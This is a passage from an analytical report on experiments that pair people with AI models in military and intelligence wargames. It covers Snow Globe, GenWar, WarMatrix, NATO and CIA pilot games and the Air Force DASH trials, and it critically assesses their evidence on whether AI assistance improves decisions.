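| 1. The president reads the control's account of the previous month. | The text on her screen and the time | When her turn began |
| 2. Before seeing any advice, she estimates that Crimsonia needs 10 days to prepare an invasion. She plans to keep her reserves in the capital. | Her first estimate and plan | A baseline for measuring the effect of advice |
| 3. She questions the adviser. It puts the figure at 20 days and recommends sending half the reserves to the border. | Each question and answer, with times | The number and type of consultations, and whether she asked for sources |
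| 4. She settles on 16 days, sends a quarter of the reserves and submits her plan. | Her final plan, any drafts and the time | Advice taken or rejected, revisions and time to decide |
| 5. The premier's model writes a plan without seeing hers. | The model's full prompt and its reply | Whether each side knew only what it was meant to know |
| 6. The control combines the plans and adds an unexpected event. | The instruction and the ruling | The outcome, and whether the ruling matches what she ordered |

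Snow Globe already saves the prompts it sends to people and the replies they submit as text files. The organisers can get the first plan by adding a question before the adviser becomes available, but they need a different web page to record drafts. Hogan and Brennen designed the interface so that other developers could replace the page without changing the simulation.

Counting consultations is easy. It is harder to tell whether advice changed a decision, since the player may have intended to do the same thing anyway. For numerical estimates, researchers can calculate the weight of advice:

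(final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

The president changed her estimate from 10 days to 16 after the adviser suggested 20, so the weight is 6 ÷ 10, or 0.6. The weight would have been 0 if she had ignored the adviser and 1 if she had adopted its figure. If her first estimate had been 20, the weight would be undefined, and nobody could tell whether the advice had influenced her. For the same reason, testers should count recommendations given in words only when they differ from the first plan.

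Organisers have to report acceptance separately for good and bad advice, because the overall acceptance rate does not show whether a player can tell them apart. Suppose an adviser makes ten recommendations, two of them based on false figures that the organisers planted. A careful player who accepts only the eight sound recommendations has the same 80 per cent acceptance rate as a careless player who accepts both bad ones and six of the sound ones. To do this, the organisers have to know which recommendations are bad.

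Decision time is also ambiguous, because a player who decides quickly may be confident or careless. Timing should start when the advice appears on the screen, so that computer delays aren't counted as thinking time. Revisions can show whether the player rewrote the plan or pasted in the adviser's paragraph. Someone also has to decide whether sending a quarter of the reserves counts as taking the advice to send half. Two people could judge this independently, or a language model could do it if people check a sample of its judgements.

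Researchers can identify some of the players' habits even from a plain chat log. Brennan and colleagues could tell from theirs that only one of the six players had explicitly asked an assistant for its sources.

### What the hawks and doves show

To test whether Snow Globe was realistic, Hogan and Brennen checked whether the leaders' personas affected the outcome of the Azuristan crisis. They ran three pairings 20 times each, with a single move covering a year. The table shows exact 95 per cent intervals, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with each count.

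| Azuristan's leader | Crimsonia's leader | Runs with armed conflict | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dove | Dove | 1 of 20 | 0–25% |
| Dove | Hawk | 4 of 20 | 6–44% |
| Hawk | Hawk | 14 of 20 | 46–88% |

Two hawks fought more often than a mixed pair or two doves. If personas made no difference, a gap as large as the one between two hawks and the mixed pair would appear by chance about 4 times in 1,000, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts. A gap as large as the one between two hawks and two doves would appear less than once in 20,000. Both differences remain statistically significant after correcting for three comparisons.

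Chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as that between one conflict and four about a third of the time, so these runs aren't enough to show that a single hawk makes war more likely. If the true rates were 5 and 20 per cent, Hogan and Brennen would have needed 75 to 90 runs of each pairing to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Those runs would take little time, because the software plays a complete HAIWIRE exercise in under a minute.

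The experiment also left out the pairing of a hawk in Azuristan with a dove in Crimsonia, so there is no way to tell why conflict rose from 4 runs to 14. Starting a war may take two hawks, or Azuristan's leader may matter more because Azuristan is the country about to lose a province.

The experiment is a weak test of realism. The hawks' instructions told them to pursue their goals even if it meant war, so the result mostly shows that the model followed its instructions. That was still worth checking, because an earlier study using fixed choices had found that models took little account of players' backgrounds. The conflict rate also depends on the model. Brennan and colleagues later noticed that Mistral 7B, a small model, often drifted towards negotiation even when its persona called for something else, while the larger GPT-3.5 did so less. Hogan and Brennen warn against relying heavily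 on the raw probabilities. These runs also can't show whether AI players resemble real leaders.

### Outcomes that a simulator computes

In Snow Globe, a language model invents the outcome. GenWar, a system built by the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), which does research for the US government, instead computes the outcome with AFSIM (the Advanced Framework for Simulation, Integration and Modeling), a simulator the US military uses to model weapons and battles. Normally, an analyst using AFSIM writes down how each side's forces should behave, turns that into code and studies the results. According to Breaking Defense's *Johns Hopkins is building classified versions of its AI wargaming tools* (2025), setting up one scenario often takes a team of specialists a month or more.

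The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory's *Generative AI Wargaming Promises to Accelerate Mission Analysis* (2025) describes how the lab's researchers used a language model in place of an analyst. They built a scenario with two friendly players and one enemy, each of which could be a person or a model. They also got a new scenario running in less than two weeks.

A GenWar user types an order in plain English. A chatbot translates it into input for AFSIM, and AFSIM works out what happens. If the chatbot produces nonsense, AFSIM rejects it. Andrew Mara, who heads national security analysis at APL, gave the example of output saying that 16 aircraft had landed on the moon, according to Breaking Defense.

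This prevents impossible orders but not misunderstandings. If a player wants her fighters to wait for the tanker aircraft but the chatbot orders both to take off at the same time, AFSIM will run that order because it is physically possible. She may then lose the battle because of the chatbot's error. A log for testing human-AI teams should therefore keep both her words and the translated order, so that an analyst can see whether the player or the chatbot caused the failure.

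APL also wants its software to infer why players act as they do, an approach borrowed from an AI co-pilot that has to work out what a human pilot is trying to achieve. The inferred motives could supplement a log that records only decisions. But they would be guesses by another AI, so organisers would have to compare them with what the players say in interviews.

The US Air Force's WarMatrix also relies on simulation. According to the Air Force's *USAF GE 26 showcases new AI-enabled WarMatrix wargaming capability* (2026), more than 150 people took part in WarMatrix's first game, a two-week event in Virginia that ended on 27 March 2026. They played more than six moves, each covering 24 hours. The Air Force calls WarMatrix a "human–machine teaming system" and reports that it recorded decisions and evidence in ways not previously possible at this scale.

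*WarMatrix*, a later U.S. Air Force slide deck, describes how players can express a commander's intent in ordinary language while they plan, and how the software checks whether the plan is physically feasible. AFSIM then determines the result of every engagement. The system holds 1.2 million data points on about 22,000 platforms, such as aircraft and ships. The Air Force plans to have AI generate courses of action, which are proposed plans with forces, timing and risks, and to let users play against an AI.

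Consistency is one reason to prefer computed outcomes. The Air Force lists repeatable adjudication among the system's benefits, whereas Epstein's AI judges sometimes ruled differently on the same action. If a team does better with an assistant when adjudication is repeatable, the organisers need not worry that inconsistent rulings explain the improvement.

The Air Force also claims that WarMatrix cut the time needed to develop a game or an operational plan by 70 to 80 per cent. It doesn't explain how it measured this, and its officials give different estimates of how long the old process took. The slides list 12 to 18 months for a traditional wargame, while Thomas Lawhead, a senior Air Force strategy official, told a conference in January 2026 that developing one took six months to a year, as Heckmann (2026) reported.

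Faster simulation shortens a wargame less when people are playing in it. Stassis (2026), in *US Air Force debuts operational AI wargame system*, reports that the Air Force had been looking for simulations that run 10,000 times faster than real time. At that speed, a 24-hour move takes less than nine seconds to simulate. The first WarMatrix game still took two weeks for a handful of moves, because people had to plan and discuss them. The event shows that a large staff can use the system, but the Air Force hasn't published anything about how well players judged the AI's output, so it doesn't show whether they make better decisions with it.

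A simulator can also compute only what its designers modelled. AFSIM can calculate whether a missile reaches a ship, but not whether Crimsonia's premier would accept neutral rule over Tyriana for ten years. An organisation testing military planners could use a simulator for most of its rulings, but one testing diplomats or political analysts will need a person or a language model to make them.

APL has also built a system for that kind of game, the Strategic AI Gaming Engine (SAGE), in which language models can play the members of a National Security Council meeting, advise a human player, act as foreign leaders or referee the result. Army Times reports that APL planned to open a GenWar lab in 2026 where people would play with AI staff advisers and could work directly with the computer models behind the game. Such a lab could test an assistant's advice against computed results.

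### When invention helps and when it ruins the test

Hogan and Brennen argue that open-ended automated games depend on hallucination, a model's tendency to make things up, and that a model without it "would create more problems than it solves".

Only some inventions are useful, though. A game needs a model that can make up an answer where no fact exists, such as how a crowd in Tyriana reacts to a curfew, but the model shouldn't contradict the scenario by giving Azuristan twelve nuclear weapons when the text specifies ten. Harmful inventions also include plans that the players never made, which Hogan and Brennen list among the problems with adjudication.

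In the sample game, the premier mistakenly calls the province "Tyria" instead of Tyriana in a plan, and the control copies the wrong name into its account of the month. The error is harmless, but it shows how one model's mistake can enter the history that every agent reads on the next turn.

The same process can make a false statement true in the game. Suppose the military adviser tells the president that only one bridge over the border river is strong enough for tanks, although the scenario doesn't mention a river. She doesn't check, and orders her engineers to blow up the bridge. The control receives her plan with an instruction to weave it into a story, so it writes that Crimsonia's tanks are stuck on the far bank. The game has rewarded her for trusting a claim the adviser made up. A simulator with a map of the border would have sent the tanks across the next bridge, or shown that there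 was no river.

A careful player may do worse in the same situation. If she asks where the claim about the bridge came from and gets no good answer, she may ignore it and lose the province. The log will record that she rejected useful advice, although her caution would have been right at work. In a game like this, neither the team's results nor a survey in which players rate their assistant as accurate can show whether people catch false statements.

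A model's inventions do much less harm when the aim is to generate ideas. Breaking Defense reported that James Miller, a former Pentagon official at APL, admitted at a wargaming conference that SAGE "loves to go off the rails" when models play every role. He argued that even the crazier outcomes can be worth thinking about. That is reasonable when a person reads the result and decides whether to take it seriously. But such outcomes are a poor basis for scoring a team, because an absurd turn of events may determine whether the team looks competent.

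Organisers can keep most of the freedom to invent details and still test whether people check facts. Before the game, they list, say, 40 facts that nobody may change, including the number of nuclear weapons, the river crossings and the size of the reserves. The control receives the full list each time it makes a ruling, and the human players get documents where they can look up the facts. The assistant then misstates four of them. Organisers count how many of the four each player catches and how many true statements the player wrongly rejects. Anything not on the list can still be invented and doesn't count towards the score. A person should still check the rulings, since a model can contradict a list in its own prompt.

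A database like the one in WarMatrix could supply many such facts. If an assistant gives the wrong range for an aircraft, the organisers can prove it and the player can look it up. They could not use the database to disprove a false claim about the enemy's intentions.

History is a better source for political games. Brennan and colleagues mention that In-Q-Tel connected Snow Globe to a collection of 496 historical crises. The guide from IQT Labs uses a historical crisis, the grounding of a Soviet submarine near a Swedish naval base in 1981, but renames Sweden Glacia and the Soviet Union Taigastan. The scenario includes many dates, meetings and demands that an assistant could get wrong. However, the text keeps the Swedish prime minister's name and the submarine's number, U-137, so a player could look up how the crisis ended, and the assistant's training data may already include the outcome.

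## Pilot games in which people worked with or against AI

Since 2025, several organisations have run games involving both people and language models and published short accounts of them. The AI advised players in a game that the CIA and In-Q-Tel ran together, helped to referee at a NATO training centre, played Russia against NATO officers at George Mason University, and analysed the record of Global 21 at the US Naval War College. All four games exposed problems that the organisers could address. They provide much less evidence on whether the AI helped people do better work.

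### Players who chose their own adviser

In-Q-Tel and the CIA's Directorate of Digital Innovation wanted to learn what new techniques emerge "when conversational AI becomes a trusted partner for intelligence officers", and how AI could make officers more effective. They did not set out to learn whether officers might do worse with an assistant.

In a play-test before the April 2025 game, the assistants ran on Mistral 7B, an open model small enough to run on In-Q-Tel's own computers. Its knowledge ended in 2022, which disappointed players who used it like a search engine and wanted current events as well as details of the fictional crisis. For some of them, the disappointment spoiled the whole game. Brennan and colleagues suspect that using ChatGPT had shaped what the players expected from any chatbot.

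The play-test also led the team to drop its plan for personal assistants. The team had surveyed participants about what they wanted from an assistant and written a persona for each person, but the resulting assistants behaved much alike. Brennan and colleagues think both the survey and the personas needed work. They also came to doubt that people can say what they want from a new tool before seeing what it does.

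Three things changed for the April game. GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model, replaced Mistral 7B. Players received a user guide with sample prompts. Each player also picked one of six ready-made personas instead of getting a personal assistant. The Pacifist preferred the least aggressive course of action and the Aggressor the most aggressive. The Tactician concentrated on immediate problems and the Strategist on long-term ones. Detail Oriented wrote specific plans, while Big Picture kept to overall goals.

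The feedback this time was strongly positive, but because the three changes were made together, nobody can tell which of them helped. An office that wanted to copy the remedy would not know whether it needs the larger model or only the user guide, which costs almost nothing.

Six players worked with their AI assistants and each other on a response to a crisis between countries with invented names. According to the chat logs, they used the assistants to get oriented, look up facts, explain concepts and actors, compare courses of action, organise information, and draft recommendations. The mix of uses changed as the game went on. Some answers ran to more than 1,000 words. The players' behaviour suggested that they disliked the long answers, but nobody asked them. Brennan and colleagues now recommend giving players sample prompts that produce shorter answers.

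A survey after the game gave these results:

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Rating of the experience | 4.25 out of 5 on average |
| Did the assistant seem accurate? | All agreed |
| Did it help you or your team achieve your goals? | Three-quarters said yes |
| Did it suggest a course of action you had not considered? | Three-quarters said yes |
| Could it handle ambiguous prompts? | Half agreed, the rest were neutral |

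Three-quarters of six is four and a half people, so fewer than six players probably answered. The average rating of 4.25 also suggests this, because if everyone gave a whole number, that average is possible with four respondents but not with five or six. With four respondents, "three-quarters" would mean three people, and two players' opinions would be missing. If those two had answered, the share who found the assistant helpful could have been anything from three in six to five in six.

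The players' unanimous answer about accuracy shows only what they believed. Much of what the assistant told them was about invented countries, but it also drew on real events, as when one player asked the Tactician about Ukraine. The organisers could have checked such answers afterwards and reported how many were right.

The chat logs are better evidence than the survey because they record what players did. Only one player, who had considerably more experience writing prompts than the others, explicitly asked for sources. This player also asked the assistant to show its reasoning, varied the prompts more, and put more effort into refining the answers. So at least some of the people who called the assistant accurate never asked where its claims came from. They may have judged by their own knowledge, or by how confident the answers sounded.

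Brennan and colleagues take this as a sign that officers with better digital skills will use AI differently. That may be true, but one player isn't enough to show it, since this one may have been sceptical by nature. Asking for sources is also only the first step in checking an answer. A language model can invent a source as easily as a fact, so somebody still has to look the source up.

Players used all six personas, and the personas differed. When asked for military options, the Aggressor listed aggressive strategies in detail. The Tactician covered both short-term and long-term considerations in its answer about Ukraine, but steered the player towards the country's immediate role. Brennan and colleagues see considerable value in letting people choose the kind of advice they get. However, a player who already favours force may choose the adviser most likely to agree. Free choice also makes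 it hard to learn how a persona affects a plan, because the players who picked the Aggressor may have been more aggressive to begin with. The organisers could have avoided this by assigning the personas at random.

The authors evaluated their own organisations' game and software. They also took their definition of human-AI teaming from GPT-4o, the model that had advised the players. They mention a series of jointly designed games but describe only the first. The next game was to include declassified documents, simulated intelligence reports and more complicated crises. Neither organisation appears to have published results from it.

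### A referee that explained the rules better than it applied them

In-Q-Tel could fix its main problem partly by buying a better model, but NATO's Joint Warfare Centre in Stavanger, Norway, found a different kind of remedy in its first AI-enabled wargame. The centre played the game, Frontlines of Rasputitsa, on 28 November 2025 to find out whether human-AI teaming is viable in military wargames, according to its *From Strategy to Code* (2025). It tried language models in four jobs: ruling on moves, helping players, running one side without human help, and writing scenarios.

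The pilot had three phases. In the first, AI played an entire game without people. The story was coherent, but the AI made what the centre calls critical procedural failures. People joined in the second phase, and the AI helped them with rulings, explained the rules and interpreted what they were trying to do. It taught the rules well but applied them inaccurately. For the third phase, the organisers rewrote the rules in structured formats and schemas, and the AI then followed them much better and gave clearer rulings.

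A schema is a template that fixes which pieces of information an entry must contain. Suppose a rulebook has a paragraph explaining that tanks cover only about half their usual distance off-road during the thaw. In a schema, the same rule might have four fields: unit type (tank), terrain (off-road), season (thaw) and movement (50 per cent). A model that works from the paragraph can overlook the thaw and still write a convincing account of an armoured advance. If it has to fill in the fields for every move, it has fewer chances to skip a condition, and ordinary software can check the arithmetic.

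This probably explains how the AI-only game could be both coherent and wrong. It also suggests a risk for human players, who have good reason to trust a referee's next ruling after it explains a rule correctly. Newcomers are the least able to notice when that ruling breaks the rule they have just learned.

The remedy is plausible, but the centre has published too little to show how well it worked. It doesn't name the models or give the number of players or errors. A significant improvement could mean a fall from forty mistakes to five or from ten to seven. The centre also used the structured rules last, when the organisers, and perhaps the players, had already had practice. To separate the effect of the structured rules from the effect of practice, it would have to start some groups with those rules and others with the prose version.

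One of the game's developers, a wargame designer whom the centre identifies as Dr Andras, concluded that AI can give meaningful help to designers and facilitators "when properly structured". This claim is narrower than the pilot's aim might suggest, because a model that helps designers and facilitators apply a rulebook may be no use to an officer deciding whether to cross a river.

Another NATO-linked body had tried AI as an adviser two months earlier. The Mountain Warfare Centre of Excellence's *Multidomain Operations Wargame Supported by Generative AI* describes a game in Poljče, Slovenia, meant to explore how language models, including one called BortChat, can support decisions in mountain warfare.

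In June 2026 NTSA, a US association for the training and simulation industry, reported that NATO's leaders were asking for wider use of AI after the Stavanger pilot. Major General Ruprecht von Butler, who commands the Joint Warfare Centre, told a conference in London that NATO commanders want to be ready to fight at once. High-level wargames had taken place only every three years, and the leaders who played in one had moved to other posts by the next. That is a good reason to want games that are quicker to set up, but the pilot's published results don't show that such games would leave leaders better prepared.

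### Fifteen officers against an AI Russia

George Mason University's National Security Institute had people play against an off-the-shelf chatbot to test whether it could stand in for an adversary in an international crisis. Human experts usually play that part, but they are hard to book and have their own biases. Wolfe (2026), in *Playing the Adversary*, stresses that the game tested the AI, not the decisions of the officers who played.

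In November 2025, fifteen defence attachés and senior officers from twelve NATO countries played against a Russia run by what Wolfe calls "ChatGPT 4.0". The game's crisis began when Russia anchored a drilling platform, under naval escort, inside Norway's exclusive economic zone near Svalbard. Each turn, the officers had thirty minutes to agree on a response by majority. If they failed, the alliance did nothing, though any country could act alone. The AI produced one package of Russian moves per turn, which a gamemaster checked for obvious errors but did not rewrite.

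The model made its decisions using a long prompt that set out Russia's priorities and gave each institution a weight, with the largest for Putin's regime. The prompt also imposed a penalty for escalation, calculated by averaging the risks of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and instability at home. Some weights could change during play. For example, the defence ministry's weight rose by 0.1 if NATO used force.

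When Norway tried to board the platform, the AI sent armed coast guard vessels to block the way, protested to the UN Security Council and banned exports of Arctic crude oil. It also staged media footage that presented the boarding as aggression, and used deniable undersea operations to deter another attempt. These moves divided the officers, some of whom wanted to keep up the pressure while others feared that NATO would lose the public argument.

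Afterwards, the attachés and four outside specialists on Russia found the mixture of legal claims, deniable operations and limited military pressure recognisably Russian, but they thought the game's Russia was too sensible. It never made a nuclear threat, used a private channel between heads of state or reacted out of proportion. One specialist called it logical and measured, qualities he or she did not always associate with the Kremlin.

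Wolfe traces much of this restraint to the prompt, which penalised escalation and had nothing about humiliation, brinkmanship or Putin's personality. It also left out the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, which is known for aggressive covert operations. If the penalty explains the restraint that the reviewers criticised, it also largely explains the tactics they praised. A player who must pressure NATO but is penalised for escalating will look for ways to hurt it without starting a war. As with Snow Globe's hawks and doves, the result mainly shows that the model followed its instructions.

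The reviewers disagreed. Wolfe reports that the AI adjusted its pressure in response to NATO's actions, but also that its escalation sometimes seemed fixed in advance. She says in one place that it had long-term objectives and in another that its aims were unclear. For instance, a proposal for an Arctic environmental conference under the UN seemed to serve no Russian goal. Different people may have held these opinions, but Wolfe doesn't say how many held each one, so readers can't tell which view was common.

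One episode shows how hard it is to judge an AI adversary. The AI declared a "Scientific Safety Zone", citing the 1974 SOLAS Convention, a treaty on safety at sea. Latvia's attaché pointed out during the game that SOLAS provides for no such zones. Wolfe lists this among the AI's factual errors. Elsewhere, probably referring to the same zone, she counts it as a success that the AI made up a legal framework, because the officers then had to debate how to challenge it.

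Such a claim could be a deliberate falsehood, as a government might tell, or a language model's mistake, and the AI's explanations didn't help to tell which. The prompt asked for a rationale of two or three sentences, which the AI mostly used to describe what a move achieved. Wolfe wants future versions to list the alternatives the AI considered and why it rejected them. The gamemaster could also have the AI mark deliberate falsehoods in a private note before each move, and then check every unmarked claim. The AI also offered Poland better terms for liquefied natural gas, which Russia doesn't export to Poland. This error can hardly have been a bluff, and the gamemaster evidently let it through.

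The Latvian attaché's correction is encouraging because an expert under time pressure caught an AI's false statement. But officers have good reason to doubt an enemy's legal arguments, and they might have accepted the same statement from an assistant on their own side.

Some participants said that the AI's speed kept them under constant pressure. Wolfe presents this as a strength, but the speed came from the software, and she notes among the limitations that real Russian operations suffer from bottlenecks, corruption and bad information, none of which slowed the AI. She also gives the length of the crisis as about 24 hours for all five turns in the main text but about 24 hours for each turn in an appendix. The correct length matters for judging whether Moscow could have coordinated all those moves in time.

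Wolfe also concludes that the AI was good at creating the kind of difficult choices a human team playing Russia would have created. No human team played Russia, so this is a guess. The organisers could test it by having Russia specialists write moves for the same five turns and asking reviewers to rate both sets without knowing who wrote which. Hiding who wrote the moves would also remove a possible bias, since reviewers may be quicker to find moves logical when they know a computer wrote them.

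Wolfe heads the institute's wargaming programme, so she was assessing her own organisation's game. Still, she brought in outside reviewers and published their criticisms at length, along with the mistakes in the prompt.

US Marines and other service members are expected to fight an AI-controlled adversary in simulations with drone swarms and carrier strike groups, according to *Military service members to square off against AI in ‘Mindgame’ tournament* (Harper, 2026). They will also have a language-model tool for reviewing their play afterwards. A tournament's wins and losses are easier to count than opinions about plausibility, but an AI can win simulated battles without behaving like any real enemy.

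### An AI analyst that missed what mattered

In Global 21, a game that the Naval War College ran for the US Pacific Fleet, analysts tried out AI in work that players hardly see. During the game, they uploaded its data to the Multi-Agent Generative Engine (MAGE), a system from the Air Force Wargaming Institute, which helped identify findings relevant to the game's research questions. The analysts kept these findings separate from their own, then compared the two sets. They also used several other language models on the college's secure network.

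Compton and colleagues conclude that the tools were good at describing the game but unreliable at analysing it. A tool might report an event without identifying why it was important. In a large battle, losing a ship may matter less than losing a capability only that ship had, and a small decision may prove to be a mistake several turns later. Experienced analysts notice such connections because they know the forces and the scenario. The tools could produce summaries that were each correct but together gave a false picture of the game.

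Poor records were part of the problem. A single decision might be recorded across a map in a slide deck, a line in a spreadsheet and an observer's notes, and referees describing the same fight might identify the same ship by its name, its hull number or a three-letter code. Compton and colleagues recommend giving every unit one identifier that everybody uses, keeping a time-stamped record of each decision that links the player's reasons to the outcome, and noting who made each observation. These changes would help human analysts immediately and make it possible to trace an AI-generated finding back to its evidence.

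Anyone testing a human-AI team in a game of this size would need such records, because it was often unclear whose decision had produced a result. Global 21 used a set of simulations called Virtual Wizard to work out which ships found and tracked each other. The simulations required exact courses and speeds, but the commanders gave much broader orders. A few players therefore served as a "Battle Watch" and made minute-by-minute tactical decisions within those orders. Analysts then had to separate the watch's decisions from the commanders'. If a commander's staff had planned with an AI assistant and won, organisers who skipped this step might have credited the assistant with a victory that an officer on the watch had secured.

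This pilot had the best built-in comparison of the four because people and an AI worked on the same material and kept their results separate. Compton and colleagues don't say how far the two sets of findings agreed. If, for example, the analysts had 30 findings and MAGE had 40, with 15 on both lists, MAGE would have found half of what the analysts found and added 25 of its own. The overlap alone wouldn't show whether those 25 were noise or things the analysts had missed, but a panel could judge that by rating all 55 findings without knowing where each came from.

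The authors' leanings differ from In-Q-Tel's. Two of them had already warned in *Too Much Tech Can Ruin Wargames* (Compton, Mroszczyk and Tattar, 2025) of automation bias, so they are unlikely to be promoting the tools, though sceptics can also find what they expect. They say their conclusions apply only to the tools they used, within their network's security limits and with the data as the game produced it. The college plans to keep using MAGE.

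### Finding faults and fixing them

In all four pilots, the organisers trace at least part of the trouble to the information people gave the AI or its users. Players in the CIA's play-test had no guide, the rules of Rasputitsa were in the wrong form for a model, the Arctic prompt described Russia's institutions but not its leader, and one ship in Global 21 could go by several names. An organisation can fix such problems without waiting for a better model. But this diagnosis also suits anyone who wants to keep the tool, and testing it requires making the changes and playing again. In-Q-Tel and the Joint Warfare Centre did this and reported better results. Wolfe, and Compton and colleagues, have published lists of changes but no second game.

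Pilot games are well suited to finding problems, because one frustrated player can be enough to reveal one. Showing that a team with AI makes better decisions takes much more evidence, and the four accounts have similar gaps in that evidence.

| Game | What the organisers compared | What they published | Who judged the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIA and In-Q-Tel | A play-test and a later game, with three changes between them | Survey answers and examples from chat logs | The players and the organisers |
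| Frontlines of Rasputitsa | Play before and after restructuring the rules | A general description, without scores | The organisers |
| George Mason's Arctic game | Nothing | Opinions, without counts | The players and four outside specialists |
| Global 21 | Findings from an AI system and from human analysts | General conclusions, without rates of agreement | The organisers |

None of the organisers reports having a comparison group that did the same task without AI, or gives a count of right and wrong answers. People from the organisation that ran each game wrote the account of it, and only George Mason brought in outside judges.

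Adding a control group to a game as small as the CIA's would not have helped much. If three players had used an assistant and three had not, the three with an assistant would have produced the three best plans one time in twenty by luck alone. The six players actually worked together as a single team, so there was no other team to compare them with. An organisation that wants to know whether assistants improve plans needs several separate teams with assistants and several without.

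Scoring individual answers yields more data from a small group. Six players are too few to show that lapses are rare, but if the organisers had planted some false statements, an afternoon of play would have given them several dozen decisions to score. They could then have compared the players' belief that the assistant "seemed accurate" with the number of false statements the players accepted.

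## Air Force trials of planners against AI tools

Unlike the pilot games, a series of US Air Force trials included people who did the same task without AI and a count of how many plans would work. The series, DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), tests software for air battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during a battle. In each two-week event, programmers from several companies and the Air Force write tools in an unclassified office in Las Vegas, and battle managers try them in a simulated battle.

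*AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (DefenseScoop, 2025) reports that the Air Force divides the work of commanding a battle into 52 decisions. Each of the three DASH sprints in 2025 focused on one of these decisions, and DefenseScoop's reporter watched part of the second sprint. Nearly all the published figures, though impressive, describe how well the software did by itself.

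### DASH 1: a faster crew

In April 2025, four companies and a team of Air Force coders built tools that recommended actions in a battle, such as attacks, rescues or resupply. US and Canadian battle managers played one scenario with their usual equipment, then a similar one with the new tools.

*Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), the Air Force's own account, gives the initial results. On average, people working with the tools made decisions in a seventh of the time they took without them. The software also responded to more than twice as many problems as the people alone and generated three times as many valid solutions, with about the same error rate.

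Only the change in decision time describes people using the tools, a distinction that is easily lost in retelling. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* reported that the aids doubled the number of problems humans could address, whereas the official quoted by Henley credited those responses to the software. The two counts can differ because a tool can respond to 20 problems while its users have time to act on only 12.

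The crews used the tools second, so practice may account for some of the gain, as in the Stavanger pilot, but probably not all of it. The second scenario may also have been easier. And a shorter decision time doesn't show that the decisions were better.

### DASH 2: more plans, and more mistakes to find

The task in July 2025 was to choose the best available weapon system for destroying a target. Captain Steven Mohan, one of the battle managers, told DefenseScoop that such a system might combine one weapon on one aircraft, a second weapon on another, an intelligence aircraft in support and a data link between them. Six companies and a military team built tools that ranked the options, and tested the tools in 45-minute simulations. The programmers often sat next to the battle managers, who told them what to fix.

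According to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), the AI tools made recommendations in less than ten seconds and generated 30 times more options than people working without them. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. The department said the software was about as accurate as people.

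Major General Robert Claude, who represented the Space Force on the team behind the trials, sounded more cautious when he spoke to journalists at a conference that September. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reported him as saying that people had produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes and AI had produced ten in roughly eight seconds, but that the AI's "weren't necessarily completely viable". The mistakes were subtle. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of a tool that might match an infrared-guided weapon to a target without accounting for cloud. He blamed the mistakes on the two-week schedule, which left no time to build in all the checks, and expected that people would have to review the plans for the foreseeable future.

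Claude's remark and the official account can both be true, because people make mistakes too. A tool that is as accurate as people can still leave the reviewer with many more mistakes to find if it produces more plans. The only accuracy figure published for DASH 2 is about 70 per cent, for one company's tool. If people's plans were also viable 70 per cent of the time, three human plans would include about one bad plan, and ten machine plans would include three. At the same accuracy, a tool that produced 6,000 solutions to 20 problems would give the reviewer 300 per problem, about 90 of them bad.

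Ranking the 300 suggestions helps because nobody has to read them all. But the error rate that matters to users is then the rate among the first few, and the Air Force hasn't published it.

According to the official account, a single change to the tool that scored 70 per cent would have raised its score above 90 per cent. That estimate is for problems whose answers the tool's makers had already seen, so a fair test of the change needs new problems.

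Estimates of the speed-up vary even more. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the trials, told DefenseScoop that the machines were 16 times faster. Claude's figures, 16 minutes for people and eight seconds for the machines, imply 120 times, and Breaking Defense calculated 400 times from the number of plans produced per second. None of these figures includes the time a person needs to check the plans. If checking takes 30 seconds for each of ten plans, the crew needs a little over five minutes, and the speed-up falls to about three times.

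### DASH 3: 97 per cent against 48

In the third sprint, in September 2025, participants had to produce complete courses of action. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* lists some of the problems: planning an airstrike, redirecting aircraft whose home base had been damaged, investigating a strange electromagnetic signal and protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship. Six companies and an Air Force team supplied the tools, and the battle managers came from the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom.

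Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people typically took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, of which 48 per cent were "viable and tactically valid". The tools took less than a minute, and the best of them scored 97 per cent. Ohlund said that his team had seen no hallucinations, but a plan without hallucinations could still contain the kind of error Claude described, such as overlooking the weather.

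Ohlund himself gave Breaking Defense several reasons for caution. The organisers had deliberately chosen problems outside the battle managers' normal training. Most participants knew air operations, but the problems also involved ships, satellites and electronic warfare. One participant, an enlisted airman with two years' training, had no experience of electronic warfare. The organisers also put everyone under time pressure.

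The data were also unfamiliar to the battle managers, who normally work with classified figures for real weapons. The trial used unclassified approximations because getting new software approved for classified networks can take months. People and tools received the same briefing of about 20 pages, which included tables of missiles and jammers and their chances of success. The people forgot or misremembered some of it under pressure.

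All this makes 48 per cent a poor estimate of how well battle managers plan in their usual work. It may be a better estimate of how they would plan in the first days of a war involving every service at once, the situation the Air Force wants the tools for. According to SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, the group included both junior and senior people, so results broken down by experience would help to show whether inexperience affected the score. If the senior people scored, say, 80 per cent, training might be the remedy, but the case for software would be stronger if they also scored 48 per cent.

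Programmers at the company with the best tool had prepared its data with particular care. They had put the numbers into a consistent form, adjusted every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance for the software. The tool's 97 per cent therefore partly reflects their work, which its planning time of less than a minute does not include. In a real battle, new reports would arrive in whatever form their writers chose. A fairer comparison would give the battle managers the tidied data too.

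The score also provides little evidence about the fault that Claude described, because a tool could have scored 97 per cent without having to notice cloud over a target. Henley explains that the simulation couldn't fully include weather, so the organisers announced its effects by hand, for example by closing an airfield. Ohlund said that weather wasn't a primary focus of the trial.

### Why the best of six looks better than it is

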